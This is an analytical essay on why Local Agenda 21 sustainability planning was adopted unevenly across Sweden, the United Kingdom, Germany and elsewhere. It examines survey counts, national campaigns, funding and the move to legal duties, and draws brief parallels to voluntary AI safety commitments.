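# Why Local Agenda 21 was adopted unevenly, and what that suggests about voluntary AI safety commitments

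## What Local Agenda 21 asked for and where it was adopted

Agenda 21 is a non-binding plan of action for sustainable development. The governments of 178 countries adopted it in June 1992 at the United Nations Conference on Environment and Development, or Earth Summit, in Rio de Janeiro. In Chapter 28, they called on every local authority to consult its residents and write, with them, a sustainable development plan for its own area. Local Agenda 21 (LA21) refers to both the local plan and the consultation that produces it. By the end of 2001, about 6,400 local authorities in 113 countries had started one. More than 80% of them were in Europe, but adoption was uneven there too, with almost every municipality in Sweden taking part and hardly any in France.

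Voluntary commitments by AI companies raise a similar question of who takes part and who then does the work. Since 2023, frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made a series of voluntary safety commitments. One is to publish a frontier AI safety framework, a document that sets out how the developer will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Like an LA21 plan, a safety framework is written at the request of governments by an organisation that decides most of the content itself. In both cases, outsiders can count signatures easily but will find it much harder to tell whether anyone is acting on the document. The adopters have little in common, however. Municipalities number in the tens of thousands and answer to voters, while frontier AI developers are few, mostly private and in competition with one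 another. LA21 can therefore suggest possible causes of adoption among AI developers, but each needs separate evidence.

### A request without a duty or a budget

The main objective of the United Nations' *Agenda 21, Chapter 28* was for most local authorities in every country to consult their residents and agree with them on a local Agenda 21 by 1996. The chapter also set earlier dates for cooperation between local authorities, with international consultations to start by 1993 and closer exchange among associations of cities by 1994. Another objective, without a date, was to give women and young people a place in local decision-making. Each authority was also to review its policies, laws and regulations in light of the programme it adopted.

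The text doesn't oblige anyone to do this, and its usual verb is "should". The chapter sets no reporting requirement for local authorities, creates no inspecting body and includes no penalty for an authority that ignores it. National governments agreed the text, but local authorities were expected to do the work.

LA21 had no dedicated funding either. The only sum in the chapter is an estimate of about $1 million a year for 1993 to 2000, which governments had not reviewed. It was for international secretariat services, not municipalities. According to Brugmann's *Locating the 'Local Agenda'*, no international support arrived until 1994–95, when two UN agencies made small grants totaling less than $100,000. Municipalities started with their own resources and, in a few countries such as the United Kingdom, with help from national government. Brugmann says this is why LA21 took hold first in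 Europe, where municipal associations, central governments and local authorities could pool their budgets.

Jeb Brugmann was secretary-general of the International Council for Local Environmental Initiatives (ICLEI), an association of local governments founded in 1990, and writes as an advocate of LA21. ICLEI invented the scheme and took it to Maurice Strong, the head of the Rio conference, in January 1991. It modelled LA21 on planning that some places had already begun for their own reasons. One was Hamilton-Wentworth, a Canadian region with a declining manufacturing sector, which in 1989 wanted to align its budget decisions with its policy goals. ICLEI then promoted LA21 around the world and ran the only two worldwide surveys of it, so almost every global figure on adoption comes from an organisation with an interest in a high number.

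### The steps of an LA21 process

Chapter 28 leaves open what a local Agenda 21 should contain, and ICLEI filled the gap with a working definition. As Alebon and Klinsky (2002), in *Local Governments' Response to Agenda 21*, describe it in their summary of the second survey, an LA21 process has five parts:

1. The municipality sets up a stakeholder group from several sectors, which coordinates the work.
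2. The group consults community organisations, businesses, churches, unions and public agencies to arrive at a shared vision and proposals for action.
3. The participants assess local social, environmental and economic needs together.
4. They negotiate targets and write them into a community action plan.
5. They monitor progress, for instance with local indicators, and report on it, so that participants can hold one another to the plan.

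The results varied by place. In Betim, Brazil, the process centred on Citrolândia, a poor district that other residents had long shunned because it had been a leper colony. Brugmann reports that the district had no recreational space, so the municipality and residents rehabilitated the riverfront. They paved more than 3,000 square metres of walkway, put up 35 streetlights and formed a group to monitor the river's water quality. In Mwanza, Tanzania, where fish processing plants are major employers, the plan combined water and sanitation for hillside squatter settlements with protection of the Lake Victoria fishery.

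The amount of real consultation also varied. *Think Local, Act Local?* (Doak, 1998) uses the political scientist Stephen Young's description of four approaches a British council could take. In the first, the council kept firm control and consulted residents only in a limited way. In the second, it allowed some compromise on the final policy. In the third, it ran an open process but treated certain key policies as non-negotiable. In the fourth, which was the ideal, it shared ownership of the process with its partners and was ready to change its own policies radically. Young thought no British council had reached the fourth. Any of the four could be called LA21, although Doak considers the first clearly out of line with Agenda 21's principles.

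Many European authorities announced that they were taking part in LA21 by signing the European Conference on Sustainable Cities & Towns' *Aalborg Charter* (1994). ICLEI organised the conference in Aalborg, Denmark, and prepared the draft with a ministry of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. The first signatories in May 1994 included 80 European local authorities, which committed to enter LA21 processes and develop long-term action plans. By 2002 more than 1,400 municipalities had signed. Signing the charter, like passing a council resolution, is adoption, meaning a formal decision to take part. It is not evidence of follow-through, which means writing the plan and carrying it out.

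### How ICLEI counted

ICLEI published the first survey, *Local Agenda 21 survey* (1997), in time for the UN's five-year review of the Rio agreements. *20 years of Local Agenda 21* (Rok and Kuhn, 2012) describes its design. ICLEI sent one questionnaire to national governments, national sustainable development councils and associations of local governments, and another to its own municipal members. ICLEI counted only processes that were participatory, involved several sectors and aimed at a long-term action plan. It excluded one-off consultations and tasks that a national government had simply handed down. It found 1,812 processes in 64 countries, about 90% of them in high-income countries.

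This fell well short of the 1996 goal. According to the United Nations (1997) summary of an April 1997 press conference, Brugmann said, "We cannot report today that a majority of local governments have done that."

For the second survey, between November 2000 and December 2001, ICLEI again used two questionnaires. It sent one to thousands of local governments, to learn about their LA21 processes, and received 633 replies. It sent the other to hundreds of national, regional and international associations and institutions, to count the processes, and received 146. ICLEI counted 6,416 processes in 113 countries. Alebon and Klinsky state that it identified most of these through the associations. The 633 municipal replies equal about a tenth of the total, so for roughly nine in ten processes the evidence is a count supplied by a third party.

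| Region | LA21 processes | Countries with at least one | Countries with a national campaign | Municipal replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 5,292 | 36 | 8 | 127 |
| Asia-Pacific | 674 | 17 | 6 | 325 |
| Africa | 151 | 28 | 1 | 36 |
| Latin America | 119 | 17 | 2 | 28 |
| North America | 101 | 2 | 0 | 44 |
| Middle East | 79 | 13 | 1 | very few |

The number of Local Agenda 21 processes grew quickly but unevenly between the surveys. Brugmann's breakdown by income shows 1,631 processes in high-income countries in 1996, of which 1,601 were outside Germany, so Germany had 30. Five years later it had 2,042, and this growth made up about 44% of the worldwide increase. The number roughly doubled in other high-income countries and rose about sevenfold in middle-income countries, though from only 118.

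ICLEI never repeated the survey. Its *Local Sustainability 2012 study* (2012) refers to about ten thousand local governments, but Rok and Kuhn explain that they interviewed experts instead of sending out questionnaires. By then many places had merged LA21 into other programmes or renamed it, and Rok and Kuhn doubted that a new count would be useful. The 2002 figures are still the most complete worldwide.

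### Adoption per municipality

A raw count of processes favours countries with many small municipalities. Germany's count of 2,042 is about seven times Sweden's 289, but Sweden has only about 289 municipalities. ICLEI's summary does not give the number of municipalities in each country, so the table below compares its counts with approximate national totals for about 2001. These totals come from outside the survey and support only order-of-magnitude comparisons.

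| Country | LA21 processes | Municipalities (approximate) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 289 | 289 | almost 100% |
| Germany | 2,042 | 13,500 | 15% |
| Spain | 359 | 8,100 | 4% |
| France | 69 | 36,600 | 0.2% |
| United States | 87 | 39,000 (counties, municipalities and townships) | 0.2% |

Germany has almost a third of the world's LA21 processes but drops to the middle of the ranking. France and the United States rank equally, contrary to the idea that Europe was keen and America reluctant.

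An independent grouping of European countries mostly matches these shares. *The ISC framework* (Echebarria, Barrutia and Aguado, 2009) draws on a 2005 report by the Swiss Federal Office for Spatial Development, which sorted countries by the proportion of local governments that had begun LA21. Only the United Kingdom, Sweden, Norway, Finland and Denmark exceeded 65%. Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, Iceland and Luxembourg were in the band from 11% to 64%. France was among the rest. Echebarria and colleagues added Italy and Spain to the middle band, which does not fit Spain's 4% in the table. The most likely reason is timing, since they describe Spain as starting late and then advancing quickly.

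The share of municipalities taking part is also a biased measure, because municipalities differ so much in size. The average Swedish municipality had 30,830 inhabitants, according to Echebarria and colleagues, against 4,074 across the 25 countries then in the EU. A larger authority can more easily spare a full-time member of staff for LA21, and its plan covers more people when it joins. In Switzerland, only 4% of municipalities were taking part in July 2005, but 29% of the population lived in them. Countries with many tiny municipalities would look less far behind if the table counted residents, though the gap between Sweden and France is far too wide for size alone to explain.

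The American figure is also uncertain because, as Alebon and Klinsky note, North American municipalities rarely used the name LA21 and spoke instead of sustainable or livable community planning. ICLEI included such programmes when it learned of them, but no association was running a national campaign that would have reported them. The true number of comparable American programmes may well have been higher than 87, but it would have had to be about eighteen times that to raise the share even to 4%.

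### Whether national campaigns explain adoption

Alebon and Klinsky attribute much of the unevenness to whether a country had a national campaign, an organised effort, usually by government or municipal associations, to get local authorities to start LA21. They write that the presence of a campaign "correlates directly with high numbers of LA21 processes" and recommend more campaigns, especially in low- and middle-income countries.

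Their own totals only partly support this. The eighteen countries with a campaign in 2002 had about 2,630 processes, or 41% of the world's total, so most adopters were in countries without a campaign. In Europe, the eight campaign countries had 2,011 of the 5,292 processes. Germany alone had 2,042, more than those eight combined, so it cannot have been one of them.

Brugmann presents the same data as averages, which look much better for the campaigns. Countries with a national campaign averaged 146 processes, and the others averaged 40. Germany is counted among the countries without a campaign, and leaving it out lowers their average to about 19. Within Europe, the campaign countries averaged about 250 processes and the 27 others, again excluding Germany, about 46. Thousands of German municipalities adopted LA21 without a national campaign, but no other country without one came close to that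 number.

In other regions, countries with national campaigns did not always have more processes. Six countries with campaigns, including South Korea, accounted for more than three quarters of the processes in Asia-Pacific, and Turkey had 50 of the Middle East's 79. But South Africa, which had Africa's only national campaign, had 20 processes, while Zimbabwe had 39 without a campaign. Ecuador and Peru had campaigns but only 30 processes between them, fewer than Brazil's 36.

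Even where the correlation is strong, some of it may be an artefact of how ICLEI collected its data. Municipal associations organised most of the campaigns and also supplied most of the counts, so a country with a campaign had somebody who kept a list of participants and could send it in. Municipalities elsewhere might have been doing the same work without anyone reporting it. Alebon and Klinsky acknowledge this problem in the Middle East, where they think 79 is unlikely to be the full number and where much of the available information came through internationally supported programmes such as Turkey's. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because an association has more reason to launch a campaign when many of its members are already interested, and a survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

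The first survey appears to show a much stronger link between campaigns and adoption. In 1997, over 80% of processes were in 20 campaign countries, about double the 2002 share. But Rok and Kuhn report that the earlier category included countries with "established or nascent" campaigns, while the later one covered campaigns already under way. Part of the fall may therefore come from countries that dropped out of the category because their planned campaigns never started. Germany's growth accounts for another part. Without Germany, the campaign countries' 2002 share rises from 41% to 60%, still well below 80%. The remaining difference could reflect the narrower category or a real spread of LA21 to countries without campaigns, and the published figures do not distinguish between the two.

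The evidence better supports a looser version of the claim. It suggests that municipalities seldom began LA21 entirely on their own initiative, and that they were usually asked to by a higher level of government or an organisation of local governments, not necessarily a national one. In Germany the federal states promoted LA21 when the federal government did not lead, as Echebarria and colleagues report, and regional governments did the same in Spain. Brugmann examined who had first instigated LA21 in each country, and attributes 73% of all processes, including 4,206 of the 5,292 in Europe, to organisations of local governments such as national municipal associations. These attributions are rough. Brugmann made them country by country and, where the survey data ran out, relied on other research, letters from people involved and personal experience.

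### From adoption to follow-through

The only worldwide evidence on what adopters went on to do comes from the 633 municipalities that answered ICLEI's second survey. Of these, 61% had produced a local action plan and 59% said they had integrated LA21 into the municipal system. Nearly four in ten therefore still lacked a plan, which is the purpose of the process and the main goal Chapter 28 set for 1996.

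The two percentages are not reliable estimates for all 6,416 processes. Asia-Pacific, which had about a tenth of the adopters, sent more than half of the replies, most of them from Japan, South Korea and Australia. Europe had over 80% of the adopters but sent only 127 replies, about one for every 42 processes there. Replying was also voluntary, and officials had little reason to fill in a questionnaire about an LA21 they had let lapse, so the true rates were probably lower.

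"Integrated" was also a loose term. Alebon and Klinsky acknowledge that integration may not have been complete, and Rok and Kuhn restate the result as "at least partial integration". On a stricter measure, Brugmann reports that only "more than one-third" of the respondents in Africa, Europe and Latin America said LA21 was included in formal decision-making, budgeting or statutory planning.

This weakness was visible early. ICLEI's *Local Government Implementation of Agenda 21* (1997) reported that sustainable development strategies had generally been isolated from municipal budgets, land-use control and economic development, and had changed the course of urban development in only a limited number of cases. ICLEI reported this even though it had the most to gain from good news. It found the greatest effects on institutions, public participation and management. Few local governments had shown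 that they could achieve dramatic improvements in social or environmental trends, except in areas they ran directly, such as solid waste and water pollution.

Doak's account of Reading, an English town of 120,000, illustrates how this happens even where the council is willing. Reading set up neighbourhood groups, an environment centre for schools and residents, and energy efficiency programmes with local firms, and the council's LA21 statement focused on the achievements. But few residents joined in, several of the active neighbourhoods named dog mess as their most important environmental problem, and some officers and councillors were reluctant to change established practice.

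Guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development also warned in 2001 that some LA21s might be "conventional plans renamed". Brugmann quotes the passage and objects that it uses the faults of a minority to belittle the majority. Survey respondents did report progress, most often on waste reduction, public awareness, water quality and the appearance of their cities. But the surveys cannot settle the dispute, because ICLEI did not measure conditions before and after adoption or compare adopters with similar places that had stayed out.

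In both surveys, municipalities named lack of money as their main obstacle. In 1997 they also cited a lack of information, national government support and community consensus on priorities. In 2002 municipalities in every region again cited a lack of national political support. African municipalities also reported a shortage of expertise, European ones little community interest, and North American ones too little power to make decisions. Respondents in every region wanted national governments to allocate funds and change taxes to make sustainable practices financially worthwhile.

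All of these answers come from places that had already adopted LA21, since ICLEI did not survey municipalities that never joined. A shortage of money can help explain why the adopters' plans stalled, but we cannot conclude from these answers that it kept other municipalities from starting.

Local plans could not remove some obstacles. ICLEI observed in 1997 that many national governments had passed environmental and social duties down to municipalities without the revenue to pay for them, and that weaker national regulation made it harder to hold local businesses to account. At the press conference that April, Brugmann gave the example of Kampala, Uganda, where the municipality had paid to clear its drains and sewers to stop flooding in poor districts. Plastic shopping bags then came onto the market and cancelled out the gains.

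## Sweden and the United Kingdom: near-complete adoption and what followed

By 1996, all of Sweden's 288 municipalities had begun work on LA21. By the end of 2000, more than nine in ten councils in England and Wales had an LA21 strategy. Neither country required this by law. Within a few years, LA21 was fading as a separate activity in both. Many Swedish municipalities dropped it or merged it into their ordinary work while the state directed its funding to building projects. In Britain, Parliament required councils to write a different kind of plan.

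### Why every Swedish municipality took part

Swedish municipalities had the means to carry out much of an LA21 plan themselves. They were large by European standards, and the constitution guarantees their autonomy, according to UCLG's *Country-by-Country Analysis of SDG Localization* (2022), a survey by the world association of local governments. Lundqvist, in *Sweden and ecological governance*, describes their control over land-use planning as "a spatial monopoly". Legislation in 1987 extended their planning responsibility to coastal waters up to 12 nautical miles out. Some studies that Echebarria and colleagues review give such powers less weight than the "emotional capacities" that come with autonomy, meaning roughly that councils used to running their own affairs are more ready to take on something new.

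They also had environmental work to build on. Echebarria and colleagues cite Swedish projects from the 1960s that would have fitted under LA21. Municipalities had also been setting up joint associations to look after shared rivers and lakes since the 1950s, and by 1988, 178 of the 284 municipalities belonged to at least one association. But this cooperation was shallow. Lundqvist reports that half the catchments had no joint activity beyond monitoring water quality, and that only 3% had active water planning across municipal borders that included local interests such as farmers and businesses.

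Sweden, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands were the three pioneers where the national government promoted LA21 from the start. The Swedish association of municipalities also campaigned for it among its members, and a 1993/94 government bill on Agenda 21 gave local government and grassroots groups a central part in carrying it out. Some funding was available too. *Nationale Förderung der Lokalen Agenden 21 in Europa* (Angst, DuPasquier and Massin, 2005), the Swiss federal report that grouped European countries by adoption, observes that the Scandinavian countries tended to fund LA21 fairly generously at first and then cut the funding back.

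It is hard to tell which of these conditions mattered most, because Sweden had all of them at once and every municipality took part. Echebarria and colleagues point out that Switzerland, Germany and Austria met many of the same local conditions, yet LA21 did not become widespread there, which they attribute to a lack of support from higher levels of government. This suggests that capable municipalities were not enough without a higher level of government promoting the scheme. The comparison is loose, however, because most Swiss and Austrian municipalities are far smaller than Swedish ones.

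### Grants that paid for building projects

Large-scale state funding arrived only after every Swedish municipality had joined, so it cannot explain why they did. In March 1996 Göran Persson, about to become prime minister, said that building an ecologically sustainable society was a new mission for the Social Democratic Party, and compared it to building the welfare state. Parliament then approved 12.6 billion kronor for 1998 to 2000 for local investment programmes and for infrastructure and energy projects.

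Lundqvist describes the first round of local grants, in which all but two of the 288 municipalities had declared an interest by mid-October 1997. Ministers and a working group in the Environment Ministry picked 40 of them for talks on how to apply. Full applications came from 115 municipalities, and in spring 1998 the Cabinet awarded 2.3 billion kronor to 42 of them, or about 55 million each. The state paid on average 30% of the cost of a programme, and the municipality had to find the rest. A minister travelled to each successful municipality to announce the award at a press conference and point to the jobs it would bring.

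Swedish ministries normally leave such decisions to independent agencies, but this time the Cabinet made them itself, without explicit criteria for choosing between applications. A parliamentary committee later questioned whether it had treated applicants equally.

Officials promised that the programmes would be "directly linked to the Local Agenda 21 process", but the link turned out to be weak. Deadlines were so short that many municipalities could not include ideas that came up while they were writing their applications. In a 1999 survey cited by Lundqvist, Brundin and Eckerberg found that residents were less involved in preparing the grant programmes than in LA21, while local businesses were much more involved. They warned that the size of the grants, together with the financial pressure on poorer municipalities, might change the direction of their LA21 work.

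Later research suggests that it did. In *Project or Process*, Eckerberg and Dahlgren (2007) reviewed almost fifteen years of LA21 in Sweden and found that state support had grown over time. But Echebarria and colleagues, citing Eckerberg and Dahlgren, report that the money paid for projects rather than the long-term local strategies that LA21 called for. Municipalities therefore made more physical investments and did less strategic planning, and a growing number had no activities for residents to take part in.

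Eckerberg and Dahlgren describe rising state support, while Angst and colleagues describe Scandinavian governments cutting back after a generous start. Both accounts can be true, because support for LA21 as a planning process could shrink even as total spending under the heading of sustainability rose. Angst and colleagues list Sweden at €134 million a year, against €3 million at most for Norway and under €170,000 for Finland, and the only financial incentive they name for Sweden is the local investment programme. Most of the Swedish sum was therefore probably investment money.

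The grants also brought little progress towards Sweden's environmental targets. Parliament's auditors could compare seven expected effects of the first year's programmes with quantified national targets. The programmes would supply between 0.029% and 3.6% of what each target required. According to a document of Riksdagen, the Swedish parliament, the auditors doubted that the government could obtain the remaining 95% or more by other means, and suggested examining whether the targets were set at the right level. These figures cover a single year of grants, and many of the programmes' effects had no quantified target.

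### Decline, and the problem of relabelled work

By the mid-2000s, LA21 was declining in Sweden. Eckerberg and Dahlgren surveyed municipalities about their LA21 work and found "a certain fatigue" and less activity in recent years. Some municipalities said they had integrated LA21 into regular work or wider sustainability programmes, and others said they had abandoned it. Municipalities run by socialist parties, alone or with the Greens, were more active than those run by other parties. The results do not compare well with those from other countries because researchers built each questionnaire for one country, without an agreed scale, a limitation that Echebarria and colleagues raise about national LA21 surveys in general.

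The survey also casts doubt on Sweden's reputation for LA21 driven from below. No more than 9% of municipalities reported that the initiative lay with groups outside the municipal organisation. The question covered only the time of the survey, so residents may have had a larger role earlier. Echebarria and colleagues read Eckerberg and Dahlgren's results as evidence that the residents' role had declined. In the other municipalities, LA21 was by then run by the municipality itself, so it depended on the council's continued interest and on what the state was willing to pay for.

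Angst and colleagues put the share of Swedish municipalities with an LA21 at 70% in 2003/04, down from 100% in 1996. They sent a questionnaire to the national officials responsible for LA21 in 19 countries, and Sweden was one of the eight that completed it. They blame the decline in Sweden and Norway on the lack of a law, which they argue leaves LA21 dependent on circumstances, the political mood and the motivation of local people. This is plausible, but every Swedish municipality had joined without a law, and the investment grants explain at least as well why many later lost interest.

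The fall from 100% to 70% may also partly reflect how municipalities labelled their work. A municipality could become an adopter without changing anything, by relabelling an existing water programme or recycling scheme as LA21. Swedish municipalities had many such programmes because of their long history of environmental work, which also made it easy for them to join. Echebarria and colleagues report substantial doubt about whether many of them had taken up a new way of working or had simply renamed what they were already doing.

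Later, renaming could have the opposite effect. Some Swedish and British authorities moved responsibility for sustainable development from the environment department to the mayor's office and stopped treating LA21 as a separate programme, which removed them from the count even if the work went on. *Turning Point on Climate Change* covers Swedish work under other headings, including a state climate investment programme, a network of "eco-municipalities" and another network for municipalities working on climate change. The early count therefore probably overstates real change and the later one understates it, so the true decline was smaller than 30 percentage points, though by an unknown amount.

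Only research inside municipalities can show whether anything was new. *Local Agenda 21 in Four Swedish Municipalities* followed small and medium-sized municipalities in the south-east for five years. LA21 did not seem to have much influence on which natural resources they dealt with, but it did affect how they did so. It connected separate fields and involved people who had not taken part before, and there were signs of more public influence, especially where a decision affected residents directly. If other municipalities were similar, an observer who looked only at the list of topics would have missed changes that were noticeable in meetings and concluded that LA21 was relabelled work. Four municipalities in one part of the country are too few to establish how common this was.

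### Why British councils wanted LA21

British councils were in a weaker position than Swedish ones, which may have made LA21 attractive to them. During the 1980s, Conservative governments capped local taxes and abolished the upper tier of local government in the largest cities, including Merseyside County Council, which covered the Liverpool area until 1986. LA21 offered the remaining councils a new role as community leaders, and an international agreement to justify it, when central government was giving them few new responsibilities.

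The evidence for this motive is indirect. Doak, in *Local Agenda 21 and Planning Practice*, writes that LA21 gave "renewed life" to methods of public participation that many planners had put away or struggled to keep going through "earlier periods of political centralism". Angst and colleagues argue that in many countries, a wish to strengthen local politics against central government was an important reason for starting an LA21. Swiss municipalities, which had long had extensive autonomy and direct democracy, had less to gain. But neither work is based on asking British councils why they joined.

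If this is right, autonomy made municipalities more able to adopt LA21 but less eager to. Swedish municipalities had the powers and staff to act on a plan, while British councils had more reason to want the standing that came with one. Municipal autonomy alone would then be a poor predictor of a country's adoption rate.

British councils also had help. Hughes (2000), in *Local Agenda 21 in the United Kingdom*, written for New Zealand's environmental watchdog, traces the start of LA21 to a few committed individuals with some backing from the local government associations. A national steering group brought several sectors together, and the Local Government Management Board, which served councils, did most of the coordination. The Board's sustainable development unit was what the LA21 literature calls a "transfer agency", which gives adopters methods, training, advice and examples from other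 adopters. The unit produced guidance and a monthly newsletter and regularly surveyed progress. LA21 coordinators had also met at annual conferences for eight years.

Hughes calls this work "vital" and contrasts it with New Zealand, which had little guidance or networking and few councils that identified themselves with LA21. The judgment is reasonable but not quite independent, because Hughes gathered much of the material at a seminar in Nottingham directed by Tony Hams, who had set up and run the British campaign as head of that unit.

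### The target for 2000 and the 93% figure

In June 1997, weeks after taking office, Prime Minister Tony Blair told a UN special session that every British local authority should adopt an LA21 strategy by 2000. The target was voluntary. According to Hansard (1997), the official record of Parliament, ministers would work with the council associations and the Management Board to encourage authorities, but would avoid a "co-ordinating" role because they thought LA21 drew its strength from local cooperation.

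Around 67% of authorities were preparing a strategy in 1999, according to Hughes. By the end of 2000, about 93% had produced one. Progress was greater than the difference between these figures, because the first includes councils still working on a strategy and the second includes only those that had finished one. Hughes credits "strong political leadership" for the progress. The deadline probably did speed up councils that had already started, and it may have brought in some of the remaining third. But LA21 had been spreading for five years before Blair spoke, and without a comparable figure for 1997 we can't tell how many councils would have finished anyway.

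Ministers were inconsistent about which councils the 93% included:

- In February 2001, environment minister Michael Meacher said that over 90% of *English* authorities had met the target, as Hansard (2001) records.
- In April 2002, Meacher described the target as one for the whole United Kingdom and said that a "Government Office survey" had found 93% of local authorities meeting it, without naming an area. This answer is in Hansard (2002).
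- In December 2003, Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, said that over 93% of authorities in *England and Wales* had strategies in place by the end of 2000, according to Hansard (2003).

The 93% figure probably covers only England and Wales. Beckett's answer is the only one that specifies an area for it, and the 2001 answer is consistent with hers. The 2002 answer appears to give a result for part of the country alongside a target for all of it. No minister gave a figure for Scotland or Northern Ireland. There is some doubt about Wales too, because the survey's name refers to the Government Offices, which were central government's branches in the English regions. Angst and colleagues list 93% for the United Kingdom in 2003/04, but this is probably the same figure applied to a wider area and a later date, because the government had stopped monitoring LA21 at the end of 2000.

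### What the strategies contained

The government did not know how good the strategies were. In 2001 Meacher said that the performance indicators of "Best Value", a new system for judging council services, would formally test whether each strategy followed official guidance. Two years later, Beckett told Parliament that the government had made no formal assessment because the strategies were voluntary and reflected local circumstances. By then, as Hansard shows, ministers had introduced a Best Value indicator for the plans that were replacing LA21. The 93% figure therefore measures whether councils produced a document, not how good it was or whether anyone acted on it.

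In *Local Agenda 21, community planning and neighbourhood renewal*, Lucas, Ross and Fuller looked more closely at eight authorities in deprived parts of the United Kingdom, from Southwark in London to Derry in Northern Ireland. They interviewed council officers and held discussions with project workers and residents. They found that having an LA21 strategy did not necessarily mean a council was tackling social, economic and environmental problems together, and that other approaches worked as well or better. LA21 had made officers more aware of sustainable development, but residents generally did not recognise the name. It did best where staff tied it to regeneration programmes, which had money and dealt with problems residents had raised. Elsewhere a lack of core funding left it marginal, and one officer attributed the lack of results to having no resources at all.

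Liverpool's council started Local Agenda 21 willingly but soon scaled back its work. Doak recounts that the council set up a forum of environmental groups in 1993 and a ten-person environmental strategy team the following year. The team published a strategy in mid-1995. Within six months its head had left and consultation had stopped, and in March 1996 the council moved a much smaller team into its planning department. The process still had some effect. When environmental groups complained that the city's draft development plan rested on poor information, the council responded by commissioning a major habitat survey. But the officials who decided on individual building applications resisted a proposal to include sustainability criteria in all their reports.

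In Reading, by contrast, LA21 influenced those day-to-day decisions more than the local plan, most of which predated the neighbourhood groups. The council required reports on planning applications to state their implications for sustainability, and it sent the groups a weekly list of applications in their areas. One group took part in negotiations over a drive-through McDonald's that came with a community garden. The group welcomed the garden and worried about traffic, but it was Friends of the Earth, a national campaign group, that connected the scheme to global sustainability. A survey that only counted adopters would miss these differences between Liverpool and Reading.

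### From LA21 to a legal duty

The Local Government Act 2000 required councils to prepare a community strategy, a plan to improve local economic, social and environmental well-being and help the United Kingdom develop sustainably. This closely resembled an LA21 strategy, except that it was compulsory. Ministers did not abolish LA21, but said that the best way to bring sustainable development into the mainstream was to subsume LA21 strategies within the new ones. Under official guidance, councils were to build on their existing partnerships and consultation. In practice, Lucas and colleagues explain, councils could decide whether and how their community strategy would relate to LA21.

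The new plans took time to appear. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, surveyed English and Welsh authorities in autumn 2001, and 67% replied. Of those that replied, 27% had developed a community strategy. Nearly 80% of the others expected to have one by March 2002, and the rest by March 2003. The legal duty therefore at first produced plans no faster than the Prime Minister's voluntary target had.

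The Act required councils to write a community strategy, and 93% of them had adopted LA21 before that requirement took effect. Angst and colleagues misdescribe the Act as requiring an LA21 from every municipality, and they cite the United Kingdom's high adoption rate as evidence that binding law works.

The approaching law may still have helped to raise the number. The government had set out plans for compulsory community planning in 1998, so councils writing an LA21 strategy in 1999 or 2000 knew a similar duty was probably on the way. In February 2001, Meacher said councils whose LA21 strategies followed government guidance "should have gone a long way" towards what they would need. The usual threat of law is that a binding rule will follow if voluntary action falls short. Here the duty was coming however many councils adopted LA21, so a council could reasonably see LA21 as an early start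 on work it would have to do anyway.

### Did the law build on LA21 or displace it?

Voluntary adoption may have made the law easier to introduce, or the law may have pushed out LA21's environmental content. The same question arises for AI rules that have taken over voluntary company practices.

Council officers interviewed by Lucas and colleagues supported both readings. One said that if you put an action in the LA21 plan, "you can bet your bottom dollar it won't happen", while the same action in the community plan would. The officer said the council was dropping only the title. But another said that "Most of the environmental stuff has gone now" and that attention had shifted to anti-social behaviour and similar concerns.

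The first reading is right about methods in some places. Councils that had run LA21 forums knew how to consult residents and work with outside partners. But Lucas and colleagues found that officers working on community planning and neighbourhood renewal often did not know what their LA21 colleagues had done, and repeated consultations already held in the same neighbourhoods. There is also little sign that LA21's popularity led to the Act. Hughes traces community planning to a wider reform of local government, aimed at better performance, democratic renewal and stronger community leadership. Councils would probably have received a similar duty even if far fewer had adopted LA21.

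The second reading fits the wording of the Act. Environmental well-being was one of three aims, and the duty did not specify how much attention it should get. Hughes had asked in early 2000 whether economic and social concerns would dominate, as they often did. The later study covered only eight councils, so it cannot establish how often this happened. All eight served deprived areas, which gave them stronger reasons than most to put jobs and safety first. If the officer who expected nothing from LA21 plans was right, some of the lost content had also never led to much action.

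Denmark changed its law in the same year and kept the environmental content. According to a report from Folketinget, the Danish parliament, many municipalities and counties were already working on LA21 voluntarily when parliament amended the planning act in spring 2000. The amendment required them to publish an LA21 strategy every four years, the first by the turn of 2003/04. The law listed topics each strategy had to address, including a lower burden on the environment, sustainable urban development, biodiversity and the involvement of residents and businesses. Municipalities had to send their strategies to the environment minister, who reported on them to a parliamentary committee every four years. By the end of March 2009, By- og Landskabsstyrelsen, the Danish planning agency, had strategies from 94 of the 98 municipalities.

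The Danish count shows that a legal duty can keep the environmental purpose of the voluntary scheme that preceded it. Because it counts only documents, it does not show that Danish towns became greener than British ones. Where Britain lost that environmental purpose, the broad wording of the duty, which let each council decide how much weight to give the environment, explains the loss better than the move from voluntary action to law.

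## Germany: adoption rates from under 2% to 100% between federal states

Almost every municipality in Sweden and almost every council in England and Wales took up LA21, which leaves few non-adopters to compare them with. Germany, with nearly a third of the world's LA21 processes, offers a better comparison. All its municipalities were offered the same voluntary plan under the same federal government, which took little interest in it, but the sixteen federal states supported LA21 to very different degrees. By July 2004, fewer than 2% of the municipalities in Saxony-Anhalt had passed a council resolution to start an LA21, against 66% in Hesse and 100% in the city-states of Berlin, Hamburg and Bremen.

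Kern, Koll and Schophaus (2004), in *Local Agenda 21 in Germany*, compared adoption rates in all sixteen states and studied four of them closely. They attribute the differences to a municipality's own capacity, support from higher levels of government, and transfer agencies. The comparison provides some support for all three explanations, but it distinguishes between their effects less well than it appears to.

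### Five years of growth, then a standstill

In early 1997, LA21 was "still a low priority issue in Germany", and only a few municipalities had started (Beuermann 1997, *Local Agenda 21 in Germany*). Beuermann found this surprising because the constitution guarantees municipal autonomy, local groups had long pushed for environmental policy, and many municipalities had responded to climate change with enthusiasm.

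LA21 then spread quickly. Kern and colleagues count fewer than 100 resolutions in autumn 1997 and almost 2,400 in autumn 2002, including those passed by counties, the tier of local government above most municipalities. After that, councils passed only a few new ones each year. By July 2004, about 18% of municipalities (2,294) and just over half of counties (167) had a resolution.

Federal help came too late to explain this growth. The federal government created a Council for Sustainable Development in 2001, and a national service agency for LA21 opened only in 2002, the year the growth ended. Kern and colleagues also describe Germany's three national associations (for cities, for towns and municipalities, and for counties) as less interested in LA21 than their Swedish and British counterparts, which had begun to promote it by 1993.

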